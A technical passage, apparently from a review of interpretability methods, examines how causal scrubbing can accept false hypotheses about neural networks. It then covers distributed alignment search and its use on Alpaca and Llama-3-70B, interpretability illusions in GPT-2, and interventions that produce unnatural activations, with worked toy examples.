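The hypothesis only permits replacing the graph's answer with its answer on another pair that has the same result for x₀ > x₁. For positive digits the two comparisons always agree, so these swaps never change the answer. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis is correct, because it only claims that the graph computes some function extensionally equivalent to x₀ > x₁. But a reader may mistake it for a description of the steps, especially when one way of computing the function seems obvious.

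The claim and the graph can give different answers on inputs outside the dataset. For x₀ = 3 and x₁ = −2, the claim predicts "true", since 3 > −2, but the graph compares 1/3 with −1/2 and returns "false".

Scheurer and colleagues recommend more specific hypotheses. In a comment on their post, one of the developers of causal scrubbing added that the test can distinguish quicksort from mergesort if the hypothesis represents each step of the sort as a separate node. For example, among the hypotheses for the 24 orders of addition, scrubbing rejected 22 that had the correct total but the wrong steps.

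More nodes don't always help, though. Suppose the researcher now claims that one node stores x₀, another stores x₁, and a third compares them, but the first node actually stores 1/x₀. Two inputs with the same x₀ also have the same 1/x₀, so the permitted swaps still leave the loss at 0. Scrubbing checks which inputs give a node the same value, so it can't detect a one-to-one change in how the node encodes them.

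### Changes that cancel out

Scheurer and colleagues consider a second kind of failure more serious, because the hypothesis predicts the wrong outputs on the dataset itself. In their first example, the input is two bits and the correct label is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. The model returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second.

Under this hypothesis, scrubbing may replace an input with any other input with the same second bit. The first bit then becomes random, and so does the model's output.

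| Input | Label | Model's output | Original loss | Average scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average loss is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, although the loss changes on every input. Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the formula gives 0/0 because the loss with shuffled labels is also 0.5. This example alone would be a weak objection, because the model does no better than chance and there is no loss to recover.

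The second example avoids this problem. The input is a list of digits followed by a last term of 1 or −1, and the label is the sum of all the terms. The model computes this sum correctly and then adds 2 by mistake, so its absolute error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last term is irrelevant.

On (4, 9, 6, 1) the label is 20 and the model returns 22. If scrubbing replaces the last term with −1, the model returns 20, an error of 0. On (4, 9, 6, −1) the label is 18 and the model returns 20. If scrubbing replaces the last term with 1, the model returns 22, an error of 4. Each of these replacements happens a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, the last term stays the same and the error is 2. The average error is therefore (0 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2, the same as before scrubbing. Shuffled labels gave 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

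The mistaken offset makes this cancellation possible. Without it, the original error would be 0 and the scrubbed error 1, because a model that is already right can't improve on some inputs to make up for getting worse on others. So cancellation is hardly a concern for a network like the parenthesis checker, which has a loss of 0.0003, but it is a concern for language models, which can't predict most text with certainty. The choice of loss also matters. With squared error, the average would rise from 4 to 6, showing that the hypothesis is false.

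### Alternatives to the average loss

Since the average hides these changes, Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on each example. Researchers at Redwood Research told them that they had started doing this too. A commenter proposed measuring the average absolute change in loss, which is 0.5 in the XOR example and 1 in the sum example, so it detects both false hypotheses.

Another proposal is to compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's outputs instead of the labels. This catches some errors that the loss on each example misses. Suppose a network computes sin(x), the inputs are symmetric around zero, and every label is 0. If a researcher claims that only the absolute value of x matters, scrubbing may swap x for −x. This flips the sign of the output but leaves the squared loss on every example unchanged.

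Redwood's researchers kept the average loss mainly because they often want to explain an average, such as why a model does well on its validation data, in the hope of predicting whether it will also do well on a new distribution. A stricter comparison would penalize an explanation for leaving out noise that is irrelevant to that question. Suppose a model's output is the right answer plus an error of 1 or −1 caused by unrelated features that share the same neurons. Scrubbing takes the error from a random item, so the squared loss stays at 1. But the output now differs from the original by 2 half the time, a mean squared difference of 2, even though the explanation captures everything useful that the model does. One developer also gave the example of a heuristic that fires on some inputs without affecting average performance. The method's developers disagreed among themselves about using the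 average loss.

The hypothesis in the sum example fails at the purpose Redwood gives for explaining averages, even though it is arguably right about the average error on this dataset, where the last term makes no difference to that average. If the last term were 5 or −5 instead, the model's error would still be 2, but the scrubbed error would rise to (8 + 12 + 2 + 2)/4 = 6. A researcher could not have predicted this rise from the hypothesis's 100% score on the first dataset. The average is a reasonable headline number, but a researcher who reports only that number can't tell a harmless change from changes that cancel out.

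### Features that coincide in the data

Scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they sort the inputs into the same groups. Both features therefore permit the same swaps, so neither of the stricter comparisons helps.

A wrong hypothesis's score falls only slowly as the features agree on fewer inputs. Suppose a network's answer is the value of one node, which detects feature A, and a researcher claims that it detects feature B. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, and the two agree on 95% of them. Scrubbing replaces the node's input with a random one that has the same value of B. The node's answer stays the same if A matches B on both inputs or on neither, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 90.5%. Shuffling the answers would give 50%, so the wrong hypothesis recovers 81% of the accuracy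 above that baseline. If the features agree on 99% of inputs, it recovers 96%.

Scores like these are better than many researchers have obtained for explanations they believe. Redwood Research calls this a common way for a hypothesis to be partly correct. A detector for the wrong feature may predict behaviour well enough on similar text, but it will mislead anyone who relies on it where A and B differ.

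The remedy is to include inputs on which features A and B differ. But the dataset defines the behaviour that the hypothesis is about, so adding unusual inputs means explaining the network's performance on a different distribution, which may involve other mechanisms.

### Leaving out parts that hold the network back

Some parts of a network make it do worse on a given dataset. A network may rely on a heuristic that works only some of the time and have other components that counteract the heuristic. On inputs where the heuristic works, those components only hurt performance. Redwood's example is the circuit that fills in "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John at the store. Some attention heads raise the score of "Mary", and others, called negative name movers, lower it.

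Suppose the heads that copy the name add 3 to Mary's logit lead over John, a second component adds 1, and the negative heads subtract 1, for a total lead of 3. Suppose also that the hypothesis includes only the copying heads. Scrubbing replaces the other two contributions with ones from a prompt about different people, which don't affect the logits for Mary or John. The lead is still 3 because the original two contributions cancelled out. If Mary and John are the only candidates, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 95.3% before and after scrubbing, and the loss stays at 0.049.

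The hypothesis misses two components but still recovers all of the loss. Comparing examples one at a time or comparing outputs would not help, since the lead is the same each time. The researcher would also have no reason to look for the second component, because nothing seems to be missing.

### Separate draws that average out noise

A hypothesis can also score better by splitting the network's noise across nodes. Suppose again that interference adds an error of 1 or −1 to a model's output. If scrubbing takes the whole error from one random item, its mean square remains 1. Now suppose the researcher writes the error as two equal halves in separate nodes and draws each half from its own random item. Each half is 0.5 or −0.5, and the two cancel half the time, so the mean square of the total error falls to 0.5.

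This lowers the loss by 0.5, which can hide a real omission. Suppose the model also uses a term that is 0.5 or −0.5, and the hypothesis wrongly calls it irrelevant. Replacing that term with its value on a random item adds an average squared error of 0.5, which brings the total back to the original loss of 1. Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs doesn't distinguish this hypothesis from the true one either. The mean squared difference is 2 under both, although the true hypothesis keeps the useful term and resamples the error as a single unit.

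The effect grows with the number of parts. An error cut into ten equal parts has a mean square of 0.1, and with very many parts the error approaches its average. The procedure then becomes mean ablation, which Redwood Research chose resampling to avoid.

The same thing happened in the parenthesis checker, which scored higher when the researchers drew head 2.1's input in four pieces instead of one. Drawing it in two pieces gave a score in between, 81%.

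### A hypothesis that supplies the answer

In Redwood's most extreme example, a false hypothesis raises the model's score far above what it can achieve. The model receives a number and a game mode, EASY or HARD, each half the time. It has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't predict. It may answer "0", "1" or "I don't know".

| Mode | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
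|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Guessing scores an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 in EASY mode and (10 − 20)/2 = −5 in HARD mode. The best strategy for a model that can't compute the hash is therefore to guess in EASY mode and say "I don't know" in HARD mode, for an expected score of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

Under the false hypothesis, the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Scrubbing replaces each input with a random one for which the hypothesis gives the same output. Suppose the reference input is in HARD mode and its correct answer is 1. Half of the matching inputs are HARD numbers whose hash ends in 1, and on these the model outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY numbers for which the model guesses 1, so it outputs "1", which is correct for the reference input and scores 10. The scrubbed model averages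 5 in HARD mode and never gives a wrong answer.

The scrubbed model does slightly worse in EASY mode. If the model's guess on the reference input is 1, half of the replacements are HARD inputs, which score 0. The other half are EASY inputs with the same guess, which average 0.5. The expected score is 0.25, so the scrubbed model scores (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625 overall, more than ten times its real score.

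The extra points come from the interpretation, which has access to the correct hash. The algorithm uses the interpretation to choose the replacement inputs, so the choice of input passes on an answer that the model could never have found. A researcher who saw a score of 2.625 instead of 0.25 would know something was wrong. But if the hypothesis also left out things the model needs, the extra points could offset the resulting loss and bring the score back to a plausible value. An automatic search that only maximized the score would favour hypotheses that pass on answers in this way.

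### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood Research attributes all of its own examples to the hypothesis ignoring a correlation that would lower the scrubbed model's performance if the test took it into account. It proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis. If some addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

Adding detail means combining two hypotheses with an operation called join. The joined hypothesis permits a swap only if both original hypotheses permit it. If the two interpretations have the same shape, each node of the joined interpretation holds a pair of values, one from each original interpretation.

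In the hash game, the adversary can add to the hypothesis that the mode matters, so that each input is replaced only by one of the same mode (HARD or EASY). The score then drops from 2.625 to 0.25. In the name example, the adversary adds the negative heads to the hypothesis, which reduces Mary's lead to 2 and her probability to 88.1%, and raises the loss from 0.049 to 0.127. For the divided noise, the adversary requires both halves to come from the same item, which raises the loss from 1 to 1.5.

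The adversary can also raise the loss in the XOR example by adding that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. Scrubbing can then no longer change the inputs 01 and 11, so both keep their loss of 1. The other two inputs still average 0.5, so the overall loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

However, causal scrubbing still accepts the sum with the wrong offset. The scrubbed error is 2 plus the difference between the new last term and the old one, and it never falls below 0. Whichever group the adversary restricts the draws to, the old and new terms have the same distribution, so their difference averages to 0 and the average error stays at 2.

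| False hypothesis | Average before and after scrubbing | Does the loss on each example expose it? | Does comparing outputs expose it? | Does the adversary expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares x₀ with x₁ | 0 and 0 | no | no | no |
| Returns the second bit | 0.5 and 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores the last term | 2 and 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Names a feature that always coincides with the right one | unchanged | no | no | no |
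| Omits the negative heads and a helpful part | 0.049 and 0.049 | no | no | yes |
| Draws noise in two halves and omits a useful term | 1 and 1 | no | no | yes |
| Knows the hash in HARD mode | score of 0.25 and 2.625 | yes | yes | yes |

Buck Shlegeris reached the same idea by a different argument. If a hypothesis is true, every set of permitted swaps is harmless, so there is no special reason to test only the fullest set. One could choose the permitted set that makes the hypothesis look worst, and as far as he could tell this was equivalent to the adversary with the join operation. A reply described a harsher test, which replaces every input in a group with the one member that increases the error most. This test does show that the hypothesis in the sum example is false. If scrubbing always inserts a last term of 1, the error is 2 for half the inputs and 4 for the rest, an average of 3.

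Another commenter, who had worked on the examples with Scheurer, thought that looking only at the worst experiment would avoid the cancellation problems. He also expected a maximum to be less smooth than an average and to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. This is a drawback because explanations of trained networks are nearly always somewhat wrong, and a single rare exception could give a good explanation the same bad score as a useless one.

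### Why no check rejects every false hypothesis

Software that checks mathematical proofs accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Causal scrubbing offers no such guarantee because, as the examples above show, ignoring a correlation can help the model as well as harm it. A hypothesis that neglects something important can therefore still score well. Redwood's researchers suspect that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist for it.

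They conclude that an explanation of a network is a defeasible argument, one that is reasonable to accept until a better argument overturns it. Nobody will later find an equally good proof of the opposite of something validly proved, so a proof is not defeasible in this way. This view comes from work on "heuristic explanations" at ARC, another AI safety organisation. They turned to an adversary because a hypothesis can always turn out to have missed something, and it is sensible to test it by letting someone search for what it missed.

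The adversary also has an unsolved problem with rewriting the network's graph. Suppose a researcher splits a neuron's output (x₁ + x₂)² into two squares and a cross term and makes a claim about each, while the adversary describes the neuron as computing the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and then squaring it. The join operation allows a swap only if both hypotheses allow it, but the first graph has no node for s and the second has none for the cross term, so neither hypothesis specifies whether the other's swaps are allowed. Redwood's researchers call this a pretty bad problem because rewriting seems very important in practice. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

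They also expect that, by default, people won't be able to understand explanations refined in this way. They consider this less of a problem than it sounds, because in some of the uses they have in mind, AI systems or ordinary programs would work with the explanations instead.

### Claims that say too much

The adversary can only remove swaps, so it can't catch one kind of error. In the hash game, suppose the researcher accepts the correction by adding the game mode to the hypothesis, but still claims that the model knows the answer in HARD mode. Scrubbing now replaces a HARD input only with HARD inputs that have the same correct answer. The model outputs "I don't know" on all of them, so the score is exactly 0.25, and adding more detail to the hypothesis can't change it. The hypothesis passes with a perfect score even though its claim about HARD mode is false.

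The interpretation whose nodes store everything they receive passes for the same reason, because the extra distinctions it makes only rule out harmless swaps. Scrubbing penalizes a hypothesis only for treating inputs as interchangeable that are not interchangeable in the network.

A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested adding swaps that should change the model's behaviour and checking that they do. One of the developers thought something like this might be a good idea, but worried that such swaps could push the model into states it never normally enters. The test might then fail even though the hypothesis correctly described how the model works on ordinary inputs. Interchange interventions carry that risk, but in the hash game they would immediately expose the false claim. According to the false hypothesis, swapping in the model's state from a HARD input with a different correct answer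 should change the output from "0" to "1", but the model would still output "I don't know".

Redwood has also considered limiting how much a hypothesis can reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs. Each distinction that a hypothesis draws makes these inputs less random, so the limit would force researchers to draw only the distinctions that matter. Redwood describes this as a rough proposal that it hasn't thought about much.

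*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three tests and full causal abstraction as the strictest, with a method that checks each step of the algorithm separately in between. The ranking fits hypotheses that are too specific and cases of cancellation, but it doesn't hold in general, because Jenner and colleagues found hypotheses that scrubbing rejects and other methods accept.

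These examples show that causal scrubbing can accept false hypotheses, but not how often it does. Scheurer and colleagues make no claim about how likely such cases are in trained networks, and they call for tests on more realistic models. The parenthesis checker provides two real cases, the separate draws and the plain count test. The researchers caught both by comparing closely related hypotheses.

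## Searching for where a variable is stored with distributed alignment search

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both require the researcher to name the part of the network that stores each variable. The 2021 study of natural language inference tried a short list of whole vectors one by one. Searching every group of neurons soon becomes impossible, since a layer of just 16 neurons has 65,535 groups. There may also be no right group to find, because a network can store a variable along a direction that runs across many neurons, each of which also helps to store other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for such directions.

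### A variable that no single neuron stores

Their example is a small network that computes AND. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. For the input (1, 1), the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88. For the other three inputs the sum is at most 1.28, so the network is correct on all four inputs.

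The hypothesized algorithm copies the first input into V₁ and the second into V₂, and returns true if both are true. The obvious alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the researcher swaps in the source's value of V₁. Both variables are now true, so the algorithm returns true. In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs false.

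This swap fails on only one of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so the alignment has an IIA of 94%. A location with no influence on the output would reach 75%. The single failure occurs because h₁ also contains a little of x₂, so it is not noise.

The network does keep the two inputs apart, along directions that lie at an angle of 20° to the neurons' own axes. Rotating the axes gives two new coordinates:

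y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20°

y₂ = −h₁ sin 20° + h₂ cos 20°

These equal x₁ and x₂. In the new coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping y₁ gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28. The network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts, and the two now agree on all 16 pairs.

### Learning the rotation

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates k that each variable may occupy. DAS then learns the rotation by repeating these steps:

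1. Pick a base and a source, set the variable in the algorithm to its value on the source, and compute the algorithm's output on the base.
2. Run the network on both inputs and save the layer's activations, h_b and h_s.
3. Multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates a vector without changing its length.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
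5. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation from there.
6. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjust R slightly to bring them closer.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to the formula

h_new = R⁻¹( m ∘ R h_s + (1 − m) ∘ R h_b )

where m is a list of k ones followed by zeros, and ∘ multiplies two lists position by position. The training objective is to find the R that minimizes

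Σ_{b,s} CE( algorithm's output on b after the swap, network's output on b after the swap )

The sum runs over pairs of base and source. CE is the cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the algorithm's answer. The network's weights stay fixed, and only R changes. If the algorithm has several variables, each one gets its own block of coordinates and can take its value from its own source.

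Swapping whole neurons is the special case in which R only reorders the neurons. DAS doesn't allow nonlinear maps of the activation space, and this restriction matters because a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit the network.

### Hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. They trained a three-layer network that represents each object as a random vector, and it solved the task perfectly, even on vectors not seen in training. They then compared three algorithms that also solve the task. The first stores whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches. The second stores only the result for the left pair, and the third stores only the identity of the first object.

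The table shows the IIA in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, where the variables could occupy 8 of the 16 coordinates. The other two columns come from alignments that use whole neurons. One gives the best result from a search over groups of adjacent neurons, and the other gives the result for the alignment closest to the one that DAS learned.

| Stored by the algorithm | DAS | Search over adjacent neurons | Closest whole-neuron alignment |
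|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality relation | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50. A researcher who searched only whole neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't compute the two relations separately. In the third layer, DAS found no good alignment for any of the algorithms, presumably because the network had already combined the relations into an answer. The scores are somewhat optimistic, since each is the best of three runs, measured on the same data that Geiger and colleagues used to train the rotation.

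The subspace for the left pair could store the two objects rather than their relation and still pass the test, as in the earlier example of the two digits. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by learning a second rotation inside that subspace to look for a part that stores the first object's identity. The IIA was only 0.50 to 0.51, so the subspace seems to store the relation itself.

The same check had the opposite result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues trained it on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 1.00, but this subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words there, and later layers computed the relation between them.

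### Boundless DAS and the price task

DAS requires the researcher to guess how many coordinates a variable occupies. For a layer with 1,024 neurons, a thorough search would mean 1,024 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which replaces the fixed list m with a mask that has learnable boundaries. For a variable whose block runs from boundary b₁ to boundary b₂, the mask at coordinate k is

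M_k = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the block runs from 0 to 100 and β is 10, the swap at coordinate 90 takes 73% of its value from the source and 27% from the base. This gradual edge lets gradient descent move the boundary. Training slowly lowers β, and at β = 1 coordinate 90 comes almost entirely from the source.

Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and extra training in following instructions. As far as they knew, nobody had tested an algorithm this way on a large general-purpose language model before. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that always give the right answer:

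| Algorithm | Stored variables for a price of 3.50 and a range of 1.30 to 8.55 | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Above the lower limit: true | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Above the lower limit: true; below the upper limit: true | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | Midpoint of the range: 4.925 | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself: 1.30 to 8.55 | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

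The algorithms predict different answers after a swap. Suppose the base has a price of 6.00 and a range of 1.30 to 8.55, and the source has a price of 3.50 and a range of 2.00 to 5.00. Both answers are yes. If Alpaca stores whether the price exceeds the lower limit, swapping this variable changes nothing, because it is true in both prompts. If Alpaca stores the range, swapping in the source's range puts 6.00 outside it, so the answer should change to no.

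The two boundary algorithms score 0.36 to 0.40 above the random rotation, and the other two score only 0.10 to 0.12 above it. The boundary algorithms are compatible, since the first is a coarser version of the second. Their IIA can't be expected to reach 1, because the algorithms never make mistakes and Alpaca does, though it can exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85, since a swap sometimes turns a wrong answer into the right one.

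Each of these scores is the highest across seven layers and many token positions, and the best of three runs. Searching so many places could turn up a good score by luck, so tests of whether a rotation transfers to new prompts matter more. The researchers trained a rotation with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49, then tested the same rotation on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. For the algorithm with both boundaries, the IIA was 0.83 whether they added irrelevant text before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". A rotation that fit only quirks of the training prompts would probably have failed these tests.

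### Belief tracking in a 70-billion-parameter model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tested a more elaborate algorithm on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container, such as one where Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what a character believes a container holds, or "unknown" if the character could not know. It answered correctly about 95% of the time when neither character could see the other.

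In the hypothesized algorithm, the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. Next to each drink, it stores the numbers of the character and container that go with it. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model finds the drink stored with their numbers and retrieves that drink's own number, "second". It then uses this number to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

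To test this algorithm, we can use the story above as the base, with a question about Carla's cup. In the source, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. If the swap replaces the number of the drink, "second" becomes "first" and the model should answer "beer", which is the right answer to neither question. If the swap replaces the retrieved word, the model should answer "tea". The table shows where in the model these predictions held, with 80 cases per experiment.

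| Activation replaced | Predicted answer | Layers where the model's answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story, with the drinks' activations held fixed | beer | 20 to 34 |
| The two drinks, each with the other's position in the story | beer | 33 to 38 |
| Last token of the prompt, as the drink's number | beer | 34 to 52 |
| Last token of the prompt, as the drink's name | tea | after 56 |

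The algorithm also predicts the result of a control for the first experiment. If the drinks' activations are free to change along with those of the characters and containers, the stored numbers and the numbers in the question change together, so the model should still answer "coffee". As predicted, the swap had little effect in this control.

Prakash and colleagues also studied stories which state that one character can see the other. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither replacement changed the answer alone, but the two together did. This pattern fits a lookback that needs matching information in both places. They could not establish what information this third lookback retrieves.

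To find the subspaces, they collected the model's activations on 500 examples and computed their singular vectors, which are the main directions in which the activations extend. They then trained a mask to choose among these directions, which leaves far less freedom than learning a rotation with DAS. Replacing the whole residual stream vector also gave the predicted answers, so the main results don't depend on the search for a subspace. The evidence is limited to stories that follow a fixed template and whose questions the model answered correctly, though some preliminary experiments on a second dataset agreed.

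### A swap that creates the effect it measures

DAS trains the rotation until the swaps have the predicted effect, so the search may produce an effect that is unrelated to how the network normally works.

The developers' own controls give some reason for concern that DAS can find alignments in networks that haven't learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights that performed at chance on the equality task. It failed on small networks, but the IIA rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the input. They concluded that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but their result also shows that it can steer a large enough random network part of the way towards the target behaviour. Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of up to 69% on an untrained LLaMA, where always giving the most common answer reaches 66%. They also found a subspace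 that made this network favour the words "dog" and "give". The untrained network's IIA fell to 0% in every transfer test, whereas Alpaca's alignments survived these tests.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way this can happen in trained networks, which they call an interpretability illusion. Their toy network takes a number x and has three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy x, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is

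2 × unit 2 + unit 3

The network returns x. Unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 is causally disconnected, because changing it never affects the output. Unit 2 is dormant, since it never varies but would change the output if it did.

With 3 as the base and 7 as the source, the activations are (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Swapping unit 1 or unit 2 alone leaves the output at 3. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights units 1 and 2 equally, changes both units. The source's unit 1 is 4 larger than the base's, and the swap splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each unit. This gives (5, 2, 3), so the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

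For every base and source, the network returns the source's number, as it would if this direction stored x. This happens because the intervention combines variation from unit 1 alone with influence on the output from unit 2 alone, and the network never connects the two in normal operation. The resulting IIA of 100% would still support the claim that units 1 and 2 carry the number.

### The illusion in GPT-2

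Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John at the store. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

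They trained DAS to find one direction for this signal in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much of the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name the swap removed. At 100% the lead is gone, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Replaced by the swap | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
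|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Only the direction that DAS found | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 14% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons, but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't affect anything later. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part in those dimensions, as the toy example predicts. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increases the model's lead for the correct name. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything later, so Makelov and colleagues counted part of a direction as disconnected if the main name-copying heads don't read it. Removing this part from the residual stream direction changes its effect little.

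Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction in its activations, with an even stronger effect. This is probably the most informative result, because a direction that works in a random MLP can't depend on anything the MLP has learned. Many MLPs meet the two conditions such a direction needs. The MLP's activations must vary with the feature, which they do because the MLP reads the residual stream, and its output must be able to affect the direction that later heads read. They therefore expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two parts of a circuit.

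They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This may explain why ROME, a method for editing facts by changing an MLP's weights, also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

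### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Makelov and colleagues admit that calling an explanation illusory assumes some notion of the true explanation, which is hard to define. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other out, in which case swapping along one of them would reveal a real mechanism. They consider this less likely because it would be surprising for strong signals to cancel almost exactly in so many MLPs.

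The toy network shows how hard this alternative reading is to rule out. Its three units are one choice of axes for the hidden layer, and the table compares them with another choice.

| Direction | Value on input x | Change in output per unit of change |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | x | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | x | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 |
| (1, −1, 2)/√6 | 1.22x | 0 |
| (1, −1, −1)/√3 | 0 | −1.73 |

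In the second set of axes, the supposedly illusory direction carries x to the output, another direction is disconnected, and the third is dormant. There is no purely mathematical reason to prefer the first set. Makelov and colleagues answer that, in a transformer, a rotation like this would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They think heads and MLPs are natural units because these components tend to have different functions.

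In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and other developers of DAS argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the method for detecting illusions can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The first objection has some merit, because the result of the check depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of a component. Suppose units 1 and 2 of the toy network are an MLP and unit 3 is the residual stream that bypasses it. Removing the disconnected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 then leaves only unit 2, and the swap has no effect, so the direction fails the check. If the researcher instead treats all three units as one component, the part that can affect the output is (0, 2, 1)/√5. A swap along it turns (3, 0, 3)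 into (3, 1.6, 3.8), which gives an output of 7, so the same direction passes.

The experiment with random weights is relevant whether or not "illusion" is the right word, however. A direction that would exist even without training doesn't show what an MLP learned to do.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where nothing at that token position can bypass the swapped activation. The Alpaca study did this, and the belief-tracking study also intervened on the residual stream but chose its subspaces with a different method. Makelov and colleagues also recommend checking which components write to the direction and which read from it, instead of relying on the final output. For the residual stream direction in GPT-2, the heads that write the signal were the ones earlier work had identified.

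### Activations outside the normal range

The illusory swap works by setting unit 2 to a value it never has on a real input. Even without a search, swaps often create activations that the network would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same happens for nearly any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

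Grant and colleagues also measured how far interventions move activations from natural ones in real models, for three methods, including Boundless DAS in the Alpaca setting. They used a distance that measures how far one set of activations would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, the distance between intervened and natural activations was larger than the baseline distance between samples of natural activations. They stress that this doesn't by itself make the methods or the conclusions drawn from them wrong.

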